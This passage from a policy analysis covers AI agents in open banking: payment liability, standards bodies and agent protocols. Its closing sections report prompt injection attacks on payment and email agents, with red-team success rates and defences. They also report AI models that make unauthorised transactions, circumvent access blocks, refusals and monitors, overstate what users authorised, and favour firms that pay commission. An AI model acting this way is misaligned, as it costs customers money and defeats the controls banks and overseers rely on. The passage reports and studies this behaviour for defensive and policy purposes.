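An American customer would probably bear the whole loss. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the agent is not a person. If the agent's provider counts as the person who made the transfer, the exception applies because the customer gave the provider the password. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant under a different law, then the customer made the transfer. Neither reading makes the payment unauthorised. A court could still decide that a commentary about family members and co-workers is a poor guide for cases involving software.

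The customer can limit further losses by telling the bank that the provider no longer has permission. Later transfers by the agent would then be unauthorised. But the customer should change the password too, because the bank may not recognise the agent when it logs in.

In Europe, the customer can argue that they never consented to the deposit. The bank can reply that giving the password to an unlicensed agent was gross negligence, which would leave the customer with the full €800 loss. If the bank accepted the password without strong customer authentication, the customer would bear none of the loss. But if the agent also read a code from the customer's text messages, the bank did require strong authentication, and the outcome would depend on whether the customer was grossly negligent.

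In the fourth case, the customer does what the banks recommend. The agent identifies itself, and its token lets it spend up to $1,000 a month with any shop. The customer asks the agent to buy a washing machine. Text hidden in a web page (a prompt injection) leads the agent to pay $800 to a thief instead.

A European bank could argue that the customer approved any payment within the limit, while the customer could argue that they approved only the purchase of a washing machine. PSD2 lets banks and customers agree on how customers give consent, so the wording of the permission may decide the case. If the payment was unauthorised and the provider is a licensed payment firm, the provider would have to prove that its service had no fault, which would be hard after its agent had followed a stranger's instructions.

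American law protects customers who are tricked into giving a thief access to their account. Here the thief never had access, because the agent made the payment itself. The bank could therefore argue that the customer must bear the loss because they gave the token to the agent's provider.

Davis Wright Tremaine thought the exception probably did not apply to tokens that only allow access to data, and that it was unclear whether it applied to payment access. The firm expected banks to argue that customers furnish access when they tell the bank to provide it. If a court agreed, a customer who used the approved channel could be no better protected than one who handed over a password.

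### What governments and banks say about agents

The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which the Treasury ran from July to October, acknowledges that the country's payment rules predate AI. Question 15 asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change for AI agents, but the consultation doesn't propose an answer.

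The government has decided to let the FCA write more flexible authentication rules. It may keep important consumer rights, possibly including the right to a refund, in legislation. The FCA's rules would then have to fit with that legislation. Under the PSD2 rules on which Britain's are based, a customer generally pays nothing if the bank skips strong authentication. If the FCA replaced that check with one that agents could use more easily, the government would have to decide what happens to the protection that depends on it.

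Another proposal could make disputes easier to settle. The UK government wants to give third parties a legal right to set up variable recurring payments. Under one option, the third party would lodge a mandate for a series of payments with the bank, giving the bank its own record of what the customer had allowed.

The FCA expects customers to set preferences and limits in advance, according to the speech by its chief data officer. That would help show what the customer wanted, but it doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands a preference. The FCA also runs a programme in which firms can test AI products, and these tests could give it evidence on how often agents make costly mistakes.

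American banks have explained their concerns more clearly than they have said which customers they would refund. Bank of America cited unresolved liability when it limited agents' access to deposits, and Chase tells customers not to share their passwords with anyone. Chase's advice is sensible, especially since a customer who ignores it may lose the right to a refund.

No American regulator appears to have said publicly who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions. The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked for comments on four issues: who can represent a customer, fees, data security and privacy. It did not list liability between companies, though it asked how much money companies need in reserve to respond to a large data breach. The CFPB could address the problem before it finishes its new data rule by explaining in the Regulation E commentary how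 the exception applies to AI agents.

### Who should pay?

The agent's provider can usually do the most to prevent a bad payment. It chooses the AI model, tests it and decides when the agent has to ask its user. It may also have a record of the conversation and the web pages that led to the payment, while the bank sees little more than an amount and a payee. But a small provider may not have the money to pay claims, and an agent running on someone's home computer may have no provider.

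The bank can almost always afford an $800 refund. It can also prevent some losses by enforcing limits, checking payees and holding suspicious payments. But it can't make an agent better at following instructions. If banks had to pay for every mistake an agent made and couldn't recover the money, they would have good reason to block agents.

A company can spread the risk of an AI agent's mistakes much more easily than a household can. Suppose an agent wrongly pays $800 once in every 10,000 payments. The provider could cover the losses for eight cents per payment, while a customer who makes 240 payments a year would have about a 2.4% chance of losing $800 each year. It seems fair for customers to bear some of the risk because they choose the agent and give it instructions, but they can't test an AI model, and few can easily afford to lose $800.

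The European order is therefore the best model for sanctioned channels. The bank would refund the customer first, then recover the money from the provider unless the bank itself had caused the loss, for example by ignoring a spending limit. The provider could avoid paying if it proved that the customer had approved that particular payment. Showing that the amount was within a general limit wouldn't be enough, because a thief's payment for a washing machine would fall within it too. The customer would bear at most a small fixed share of the loss, unless the customer had committed fraud.

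This would require a clearer definition of an authorised payment. Article 76 of PSD2 is a useful precedent. It covers payments that a shop or other payee starts. If the customer agreed to pay without knowing the exact amount, and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected, they can claim a refund within eight weeks even though they authorised the payment. Lawmakers could extend this rule to payments by agents and apply it to unexpected payees as well as unexpected amounts.

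The law would have to require providers to carry insurance so that they could meet their duty to pay. This would raise costs, and some small providers might not find an insurer, as happened under PSD2. Regulators could let those providers start with low payment limits and require more cover as the limits rise. If insurers charged less for agents with good records, providers would also have a reason to make their agents safer.

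Agents that log in with a customer's password need a different rule, because a bank shouldn't have to cover losses caused by software that it never gave access to and can't recognise. The provider that stores the password and uses it to make payments should bear the loss when its agent exceeds the customer's instructions. In the United States, the CFPB could try to extend its rule on service providers to these companies, while still letting customers report errors to their own bank.

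If an agent has no provider, the customer will have to bear more of the risk. The bank could keep that risk small by letting customers register their own agents with low payment limits and refunding any payment that exceeds them.

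## Who should write the technical standards, and who makes them work?

A bank can enforce a £500 monthly limit on an agent only if the bank's software and the agent's software describe that limit the same way. Identities, cancellations and refund claims need shared formats too. A technical standard sets out these formats, the order of the messages and what each side does when something fails. For open banking, Britain ordered one organisation to write a single standard. The EU passed legal requirements and let industry write several specifications, while American companies formed a voluntary body.

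### Britain: nine banks pay and a trustee decides

The nine banks under the CMA's 2017 order pay for Open Banking Limited, but the order did not give them control. A trustee, whom the CMA had to approve, consulted banks, third parties and consumer representatives, and decided when they disagreed. Without that power to decide, a bank that feared competition could have delayed the work by arguing about the design.

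The system opened eleven months after the order, but five of the nine banks needed extra time in January 2018 for at least some of their accounts. The CMA did not confirm until September 2024 that all nine had met its full list of requirements, some of which it had added after the launch. Giving one person so much power also caused problems. In 2021 an independent investigation found serious failings in the organisation's governance, and the trustee resigned.

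The UK government plans to hand the work to a non-profit successor, provisionally named the Future Entity. The FCA would decide which banks and third parties must fund it, so the nine banks might no longer pay for a standard that many other firms use. The government has promised to introduce the necessary legislation in Parliament by the end of 2026. Until then the FCA can set out goals for open banking but can't settle its rules, because it doesn't know what powers it will get.

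### The EU: one law, several specifications

PSD2 did not prescribe one API design, so industry groups wrote their own specifications. The most widely used came from the Berlin Group, an association of banks, banking associations and payment processors that first met in Berlin in 2004. The group published the first version in February 2018. STET, a payment processor owned by French banks, wrote another, and the Polish banks' association led work on a third. The participants paid for their own work. Third parties could comment, but banks and their suppliers did most of the writing.

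Even two banks that chose the Berlin Group's specification could build different APIs, because it offers several ways for a customer to log in. With the redirect method, the third party's app sends the customer to the bank's page. With the decoupled method, the customer approves the request separately, usually in the bank's app. With the embedded method, the customer types the login details into the third party's app, which passes them to the bank. An app that supported only redirects could therefore connect to some Berlin Group banks but not others.

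Aggregators made a business of hiding these differences from apps. The differences have proved hard to remove. In 2023 the European Commission considered requiring a single EU-wide API standard but decided against it, partly because banks and third parties had already spent so much on existing standards.

That year the Commission also proposed extending data sharing to products such as investments and insurance, with industry groups agreeing on the standards. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI's Back Door to Finance* that Europe is now abandoning its plans to open up financial data, and that American technology giants could gain the most. The gain is plausible because a company as large as Meta can negotiate with banks one by one, which a small European firm would struggle to do.

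### The United States: a voluntary body

Banks, aggregators and apps launched the Financial Data Exchange (FDX) in October 2018. It is a member-funded non-profit that covers the United States and Canada. Other companies can use its API standard royalty-free, as Carpenter (2021) told Congress on FDX's behalf.

No law made banks adopt the standard, so it spread gradually. After a year, FDX had 72 members and 5.26 million consumers were using the API, according to FF News' *Financial Data Exchange announces widespread adoption of U.S. open-banking AP*. By September 2024, 94 million consumers were using it. In April 2026, FDX (2026) reported about 200 members and more than 114 million connected accounts. All these counts come from FDX itself, and the 114 million figure is for accounts rather than consumers, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

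In its 2024 application for official recognition, FDX wrote that its standard had dramatically reduced screen scraping. That could be true even though the CFPB still called scraping prevalent a month later.

The CFPB recognised FDX as a standard-setting body in January 2025, for five years. To qualify, a body had to be open to all interested parties and prevent any one group, such as large banks, from dominating its decisions. Under the 2024 data rule, a bank could have used the fact that it followed a recognised body's standard as evidence that it was complying, though recognition did not make FDX's standard compulsory. While the rule is on hold, the recognition has little legal effect.

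The American approach avoided a long dispute over a compulsory design, but it let each bank decide when to adopt the standard and which optional parts to include. Lux and Zhao still list a lack of standardisation among the obstacles to wider use of open banking in the United States.

### What a standard needs besides a document

PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful once broad objectives turn into defined requirements, common tests and evidence. Open banking supports this view, because two companies can interpret the same specification differently, and a bank can follow it fully while its server keeps breaking down.

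The specification needs a security profile, which narrows the choices that a general standard leaves open. OAuth 2.0, for example, allows tokens that work for anyone who holds them. FAPI 2.0, a security profile from the non-profit OpenID Foundation, ties each token to a key held by the company that received it, so a thief can't use a stolen token without that key. The OpenID Foundation (2025) told the CFPB that FAPI 2.0 had become the usual choice worldwide. The foundation was promoting its own work, but Britain used an earlier version of FAPI, and in April 2025 FDX's members were considering a security profile that included FAPI 2.0.

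Conformance tests then check whether a bank has built what the specification describes. Test software simulates an app and sends the bank both correct and incorrect requests. It might present an expired token, or request transactions with a token that covers only balances, and the bank passes if it refuses. The OpenID Foundation runs such tests for security, and Open Banking Limited has offered others for the rest of the British standard.

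AI agents would need tests as well, because some of their duties are beyond the bank's control. A test could cancel an agent's token halfway through a task and see whether the agent stops or opens the bank's login page. The tester would have to repeat this many times, since an agent doesn't always respond in the same way. An agent that opens the login page once in 100 cancellations would pass a single test 99% of the time. The tester would need about 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%.

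Britain's monthly performance figures matter because passing a test before launch doesn't show how an API performs afterwards. The 2024 American rule went further. It would have required a bank's API to respond properly to at least 99.5% of requests each month, excluding scheduled downtime, and the bank to publish the result. A refusal could count as a proper response if the bank explained it. The nine British banks failed on 0.48% of calls in September 2026, so as a group they would have narrowly passed if both systems counted failures the same way.

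The CFPB had also proposed a limit of 3.5 seconds for each response, but the final rule required only a "commercially reasonable" time. This gave banks more flexibility, but it also left room for banks and third parties to disagree about how fast a response had to be.

A single percentage can also hide a serious fault. If one request in 70 is for a payment, roughly the British ratio, a third of payments could fail and the API would still have a 99.5% success rate. A standard for agents should therefore set a minimum for each function, with a higher one for payments and cancellations than for reading old transactions.

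Banks and third parties will still disagree about whose software caused a failure. The UK government wants the Future Entity to set up a process for resolving these disputes. The entity would also monitor whether banks follow the standard, but only the FCA could punish a bank that did not. This division is sensible because a body that depends on its participants for money and cooperation is badly placed to fine them.

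The threat of a penalty has to be credible too. Until 2025 the CMA could direct a bank to obey its open banking order or take it to court, but it could not fine the bank for a breach. The American data rule carries no threat of a penalty while it is on hold. A US banking agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, is considering an industry-led body that could certify financial technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Mulls Standards Body to Streamline Bank-FinTech Oversight* (2026). Certification could spare apps and agent providers some repeated reviews, but it would not oblige a bank to give them access.

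### Who controls the agent protocols?

An agent may need several protocols for one task. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a train journey and a hotel. The agent looks up the timetable with one of the railway's software tools, asks a hotel's agent about rooms, puts the ticket in a basket and pays. Companies have written separate protocols for each step.

| Function | Protocol | Who is behind it |
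|---|---|---|
| Connecting a model to tools and data | Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic created it and later gave it to a foundation set up with OpenAI and Block |
| Messages between agents | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google created it and gave it to the Linux Foundation |
| Checkout | Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Checkout | Universal Commerce Protocol | Google and Shopify, with several large retailers |
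| Proof of the customer's approval | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, with payment companies |
| Recognising approved agents | Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa |
| Payment within a web request | x402 | Coinbase created it; the x402 Foundation now promotes it |

MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 according to WatersTechnology's *The Model Context Protocol brings agents to life—along with risk*, works like this:

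1. A company runs a server that lists the tools it offers, with a description of each and the information it needs.
2. The agent's application connects to the server and shows the list to the AI model.
3. The model chooses a tool and supplies the details, such as an account and a range of dates.
4. The application sends the request, and the server returns the result.

A bank could use MCP to offer a tool that lists transactions. But MCP doesn't define what a transaction record should contain or whether a pending payment counts towards the balance. FDX's standard covers that kind of detail, so a bank could put an MCP server in front of an FDX API. MCP also doesn't specify which agents the bank should admit.

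A2A is for cases where the other side is also an agent. An agent publishes a card describing what it can do, and another agent can send it a task and receive updates. In the earlier energy contract search, the customer's agent could use A2A to instruct the second agent. The two agents would still need to agree on how to pass on a cancellation.

Payment companies are forming groups as well as writing protocols. In August, about two dozen companies joined an alliance to standardise how agents get authorisation for payments and how companies manage the risks (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). By September, Visa and Mastercard were also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to check agents' identities (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). Block joined the x402 Foundation that month (PYMNTS,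 2026, *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments*).

Bank of America, Capital One and others published principles for shopping agents only in September, when payment companies were already using the technology (Pizzolato, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, 2026). Six banks wanted each purchase to carry a record that auditors could check, including what the customer had asked the agent to do (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). Such a record would help settle payment disputes, but programmers would need more than principles to know what it should look like.

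### What the standards bodies are doing

FDX has done the most work on agents and bank data. In April 2026 it published an initial study by its task force and asked companies for their views. It received 30 submissions, totaling more than 500 pages. At a public event in July, FDX (2026) presented seven problems, including how to get consent when an agent's purpose keeps changing, how to delete data that a model has already processed, and whether agents should be able to do more than read data.

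The companies broadly agreed on the problems but not on how to solve them. Some wanted agents to send a new signal showing which agent had acted, or who operated it. Others thought contracts and the existing registration of third parties were enough, because an agent has no legal standing apart from its operator.

FDX may produce an "agent-safe" version of its API standard. It intends to use other bodies' work on identity where it can, and to focus on consent, limits on access, and tracing where data has gone. It invited members to begin the standards work in the autumn, so banks do not yet have a finished FDX standard for agents.

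The OpenID Foundation published a paper on identity management for AI agents in October 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's basic standards, including OAuth 2.0, and hosts work on Web Bot Auth, which is still a draft. Anyone can take part in its discussions, but the IETF doesn't certify products or penalise companies that ignore its standards.

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It has also asked industry how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies. At the FDX event, Bill Fisher of NIST said that market incentives would matter as well as technical standards.

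### Which model do agents resemble?

The agent field most resembles the United States before the CFPB recognised FDX. Companies are writing standards voluntarily, banks decide whom to admit, and no regulator enforces a common design. It also has several competing specifications, as Europe did, but European law required banks to provide access whichever specification they chose, and the agent field has no such law.

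FDX began by bringing banks, aggregators and apps together to write a standard they would all use, whereas a single AI company wrote the first version of each of MCP, A2A and AP2 and then invited others to adopt it. This is quicker, because the company doesn't have to wait for competitors to agree, but banks and consumer groups often join after it has made the main design choices.

### Will companies agree without compulsion?

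AI companies have largely agreed on a standard for connecting models to tools, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's competitors adopted it because every AI company gains when more tools work with its models, and a company that offers a tool would prefer to build it once. Anthropic gave up little by sharing the protocol, since it makes its money from models. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that rival AI companies were working together on further agent protocols.

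Agreement on payments is less likely, because control of a payment protocol is worth more. Visa wants agents to pay by card, while the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase designed x402 for payments in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. OpenAI and Google want purchases to start in their own assistants, while many shops want customers to keep visiting their websites. Each company can support a common message format and still want its own rules on which agents take part and what they pay.

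Membership of several groups is therefore weak evidence of agreement. A company can easily join an alliance and still promote its own protocol, as Visa is doing. A company dropping its own protocol in favour of a shared one would be better evidence.

The Linux Foundation (2026) argues that financial firms gain no competitive advantage from developing separate frameworks for AI compliance. The foundation runs shared software projects, so it benefits from this argument. It is probably right about testing and record-keeping, because a bank doesn't win customers by having an unusual format for its audit records. But a bank may keep customers by making it hard for their agents to move money elsewhere.

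The field could also fragment if each bank decides for itself which agents to admit. At the FDX event, Sean Estrada of Stripe warned against each bank keeping its own register of trusted agents. If 200 agent providers each had to apply to 50 banks, they would make 10,000 applications in total, compared with 200 for one shared register. Large providers have less reason to object to separate applications because they could afford them much more easily than small providers could.

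Voluntary agreement looks weakest for access to bank accounts. According to FDX, most North American banks have not built ways for third parties to do more than read data, except in special partnerships. FDX can write a standard for agent payments, but it can't make banks use it. Agents that log in with passwords could put pressure on banks, as scraping did. But FDX found that some major AI companies' models refuse to log in to a bank and collect transactions, which reduces the pressure. Open-source tools can still do it, and banks report that this traffic is growing and harder to detect than large-scale scraping.

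A regulator could compel access without designing the messages itself. It could decide which functions a bank must offer to identified agents, how reliable those functions must be and when they must be ready, then recognise an industry standard that meets those requirements. Estrada likewise wanted regulators to refer to open industry standards instead of developing separate ones. Banks and large agent providers could share the cost, but neither group should have enough votes to block a decision alone. An independent chair could settle disagreements, as the British trustee did, and a board could supervise the chair.

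Britain is the most likely place to try something like this. According to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026), the FCA plans a framework for AI agents in finance that covers their identity, the authority customers give them, accountability and how they carry out transactions. The FCA already regulates the banks and third parties that would have to follow a standard.

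Britain is also testing how far fees can persuade banks to join a shared system without being forced. The government wants industry groups to run new variable recurring payment schemes in which banks can charge for access. It does not propose a power to make banks join, because it expects the fees and the planned right of access to persuade them. If the large banks join and customers can use the payments at most of them, fees may be enough to bring banks into a common system for agents too. If many banks stay out, the government will have good reason to make them join.

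## Which risks of AI agents had no counterpart in open banking?

AI agents can mistake text on a web page for instructions, and they can misinterpret what a user wants. The software that open banking governed had neither problem because it did what its maker had programmed, though a budgeting app could still contain errors or leak data. Agents that share a model may also react to the same news in the same way at the same moment, and an agent that can operate any website can switch from a bank's API to its website when the API blocks a task.

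### Following a stranger's instructions

If a customer's transactions contained the words "send £500 to this account", a screen scraper would copy them like any other text, but an AI agent might follow them as an instruction. The agent's model receives the user's request and the pages it reads as one stream of text, and it has to distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. Prompt injection attacks exploit this weakness by hiding instructions in a website, document or email, where a person may not see them. Fortune (2025) lists a drained bank account as one possible result.

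An attacker can target AI agents without choosing a particular victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 explains that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

The user may not notice an attack on an agent either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that must succeed while staying hidden from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. Text in a marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

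### How often do the attacks work?

The study draws on a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

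The table shows results for newer models, taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's September 2026 safety reports and from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security.

| Who ran the test | What they tested | How often attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, for OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra on coding, tool and computer tasks | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan, for Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 on similar tasks | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
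| PromptArmor | 21 models on office tasks | 34.9% of test cases on average |
| PromptArmor | Muse Wonder, a Meta model, on office tasks | 15.2% of test cases |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 as a browser agent | 2.64% of attempts without extra safeguards, none with them |
| Gray Swan, for Anthropic | Fable 5.1 as a coding agent, against a stronger attacker | 56.87% of attempts without extra safeguards, 12.80% with them |

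These tests used different tasks and attacks, so their results can't be used to rank the models reliably. PromptArmor also has a commercial reason to find attacks that work, and its figure for Muse Wonder is for the model alone, not the Muse assistant with its Sentinel check. The two Gray Swan results for Fable 5.1 show how much the outcome depends on the attacker. The stronger attacker was software trained on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked, with 200 attempts at each, and few criminals would have that much practice against one bank's customers.

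Even a low success rate can matter when an attack costs almost nothing to repeat. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. If an attacker emailed a million people whose agents were equally vulnerable, about a thousand agents would follow the attacker's instructions. If the attacker stole £500 through each one, the total loss would be about £500,000.

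### Can defences solve the problem?

Anthropic's browser agent has two extra layers of defence. One looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads, and the other blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. No attack got past both in 110 scenarios, but the testers had developed the attacks against an older model. Even if the scenarios were typical of real attacks, 110 without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 3%.

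Another approach, a design called CaMeL, has the agent make its plan from the user's request before it reads anything from outside. What it reads can then fill in details but can't add steps. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* reports on a version for agents that pass work to one another. No attack succeeded on one benchmark, while on another the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with safeguards on each agent separately. That seems a small loss for an agent that handles money. A false bill could still supply the wrong account number, though, so the payee needs a separate check.

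*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Attacks also succeed outside AI companies' own tests. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). A bank should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed.

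An agent that reads account data through a bank's API can still encounter hostile text, because anyone who sends a customer money can write the payment reference. But an API does limit the damage. A misled agent with read-only access can't make a payment, and one that can pay only approved payees can't pay a thief. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports a warning from a group of global banks that shopping agents could expose card details. An agent can't expose a card number if it holds only a token for one shop.

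The bank's limits apply only to what an agent does at the bank, though. An agent that can read both the account and the customer's email could email a list of transactions to an attacker without the bank knowing.

A successful attack may stay hidden, so the bank shouldn't rely on the agent to tell the customer about a payment. This makes it more important for the customer to approve new payees on a device the agent doesn't control. The bank could also hold the first payment to a new payee for a few hours.

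### Doing the wrong thing with the right permission

An agent can also cause harm when nobody attacks it. The booking that Meta's employees complained about is one example.

OpenAI has measured how often this happens by testing its models in realistic email, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and items that were easy to confuse. Every task had a safe solution. In the tests that involved transactions, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised transaction 38.0% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 6.8% of the time. OpenAI deliberately made the tests hard, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. The models got around a restriction in at most 0.4% of the tests for that behaviour, which suggests that most of the harm came from actions the software allowed.

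OpenAI then gave the models the policy its customers get by default, which tells a model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. Unauthorised transactions fell to 7.4% of tests for Sol and 4.3% for Astra, or about one test in 23. The policy helped the more careless model most. One weakness is that the agent has to recognise when it should ask, whereas a bank that requires confirmation for certain payments doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

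Suppose a customer tells an agent to "pay off my credit card". The agent pays £3,000 from the customer's savings the day before a £2,500 tax bill is due, leaving too little for the tax. The customer owed the money, the payee was correct and the agent had permission to pay. An API with a £1,000 limit would have reduced the damage, and its log would show what happened. But the bank can't enforce a limit the customer never thought of, and it may not know about the tax bill.

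The bank could briefly hold any payment by an agent that takes more than half of an account's balance, and message the customer so they have a chance to object. Delaying every payment would be a nuisance and could make bills late, so the bank should reserve delays for payments that are large or hard to reverse. A transfer between the customer's own accounts at the same bank needs no delay, because the customer can move the money back.

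### Testing agents before they can move money

A bank or regulator could also test an agent before it gets payment access. The tests would include ordinary tasks with traps, such as two payees with similar names, a duplicate bill or a request the agent should question. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious mistake less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Software can run that many, but someone has to make them varied enough for the result to be informative.

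The test would have to change often. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Models may behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI also warns that a model with no failures in one setting may still fail in another. The tester should therefore keep some tasks secret, repeat the test when the provider changes the model, and compare the results with customers' complaints.

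### Whose interests does the agent serve?

An agent may make a worse choice for the customer because its provider profits from it. Suppose an agent has permission to move £10,000 to any insured savings account. The best account pays 4%, while another bank offers 3.8% and pays the agent's provider a commission. If the agent chooses the second account, the customer loses £20 a year and probably never notices. Across a million such customers, the loss would be £20 million a year.

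An API does not stop an agent from favouring companies that pay its provider commission, because a transfer to such a company is within the agent's permission and looks the same as an honest one. A duty of loyalty would address this by making the provider put the user's interests before its own. The law could ban commissions that influence an agent's choices, or require the provider to disclose them and keep a record of the options the agent considered. A regulator could use those records to check whether the agent tended to favour companies that paid.

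A duty of loyalty would not prevent honest errors, such as the agent's early credit card payment, which was meant to help the user. For those cases, the provider needs a separate duty to take reasonable care, and there must be clear rules on who pays for the loss.

### What if many agents act at once?

Suppose a bank announces a large loss on its investments, and many of its customers have told their AI agents to keep their savings safe. The agents come from several companies but run on the same model, so they draw the same conclusion from the news and move the money within minutes. These withdrawals may cause the bank to fail, even though each agent has served its user reasonably well.

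Bank runs can happen quickly without AI. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day and asked for about $100 billion more the next, when regulators closed it. Many of these customers were start-ups that took advice from the same investors, and most of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit. AI agents could let ordinary households withdraw their money just as quickly, and act on the same advice.

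Agents could also drain a healthy bank of deposits. If a rival offered half a percentage point more, agents told to earn the best rate might all move their customers' money on the same afternoon. Apollo's estimate of idle deposits gives an idea of how much money could move. Today, most customers respond slowly to interest rates, and banks rely on this when they use deposits to make long-term loans.

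Limits on each customer's agent would not prevent many agents from moving money out at once. If 400,000 customers each let an agent move up to £5,000, £2 billion could leave the bank in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. An API would at least show the bank how much money each provider's agents could move. But the bank may not know which model each provider uses, so it could treat five providers as independent when they all use the same one.

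In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, listed correlated market behaviour and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI in finance. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike in a crisis. Both bodies were mainly concerned with financial firms, not with assistants that households use.

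There is little evidence on whether customers' AI agents could cause a bank run or market crash. There seems to be no public record of one, and Schwab's few dozen login attempts a week suggest that such agents still control little money. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, had AI models play a trading game used to study herding. The models copied other traders less than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them follow the crowd. This is reassuring about copying, but players in the game received different information. In a bank run, agents could all act alike without copying each other, because they had read the same news.

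There is better evidence that different models share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several model families. Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the overlap. Still, the result suggests using several models would not guarantee different behaviour, and that one false report might mislead many agents at once.

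Stock markets have a partial defence. American exchanges pause all share trading if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which gives people time to check what their software is doing. Deposits have no similar automatic pause, and introducing one could backfire because customers who expected a pause would try to withdraw their money first.

Spreading out transfers made only to get a better rate would be safer. A customer who waits three days to earn an extra half a percentage point of annual interest on £5,000 loses about 20 pence. Providers could agree to move such money at random times over several days. They could not reasonably ask customers of a failing bank to wait, but deposit insurance gives most households little reason to rush. Regulators could also give the most popular agents the same simulated news and count how many move their users' money.

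A duty of loyalty to the customer wouldn't help prevent bank runs and could make them worse. If a bank may fail, a customer with uninsured savings does best by withdrawing them before everyone else, so a loyal agent would do that.

### Leaving the sanctioned channel

A European aggregator went back to scraping only if its staff decided to, but an AI agent can switch from the API to the login page by itself in the middle of a task.

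OpenAI has tested how its models react when something blocks them, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The tests mostly involved low stakes and left out other controls that might have stopped the models. In a related test, a second AI model refused an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. The two tests differ in other ways, but they suggest that a bank's API should give a clear refusal with a reason instead of a generic error.

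Training can also encourage this behaviour by accident. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded a model for guessing login details, and that the model then cheated in related ways on tasks it had not been trained on. Anthropic removed the tasks that rewarded guessing from later training. When it monitored its staff's use of the model, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of responses the model worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A popular agent, however, may give millions of responses a day.

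An API does nothing to prevent this if the agent has the customer's password, and its log shows only that the requests stopped.

### Would detection, the law or a better channel keep agents there?

Detecting agents is hard because most logins come from people. Suppose a bank has 10 million logins a day, of which 10,000 come from agents. Its detector catches 90% of the agents and mistakes 1% of the people for agents. It would flag 9,000 agents and almost 100,000 people, so only about one in 12 flagged logins would come from an agent. Blocking all of them would lock out many customers. The bank could instead ask for an extra check before a payment, which would cause less trouble when the detector was wrong.

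The agent's provider can see more of what the agent does. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. A provider could use such a system to stop an agent that opened a bank's login page after the API had refused its request. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to.

The law works best against these providers. It is unclear how well American hacking law would work after the Perplexity ruling, but regulators could require, as a condition of access, that a provider's agents not bypass a refusal, and could suspend providers that allow it. This would not cover agents that people run at home.

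If the channel covered more of what the website does, an agent would have one less reason to leave it. But even a perfect channel has to refuse some requests, such as a payment above the customer's limit, and the agent may still look for another way to make the payment. Improving the channel is therefore the best first step, but it is not enough without rules for providers.

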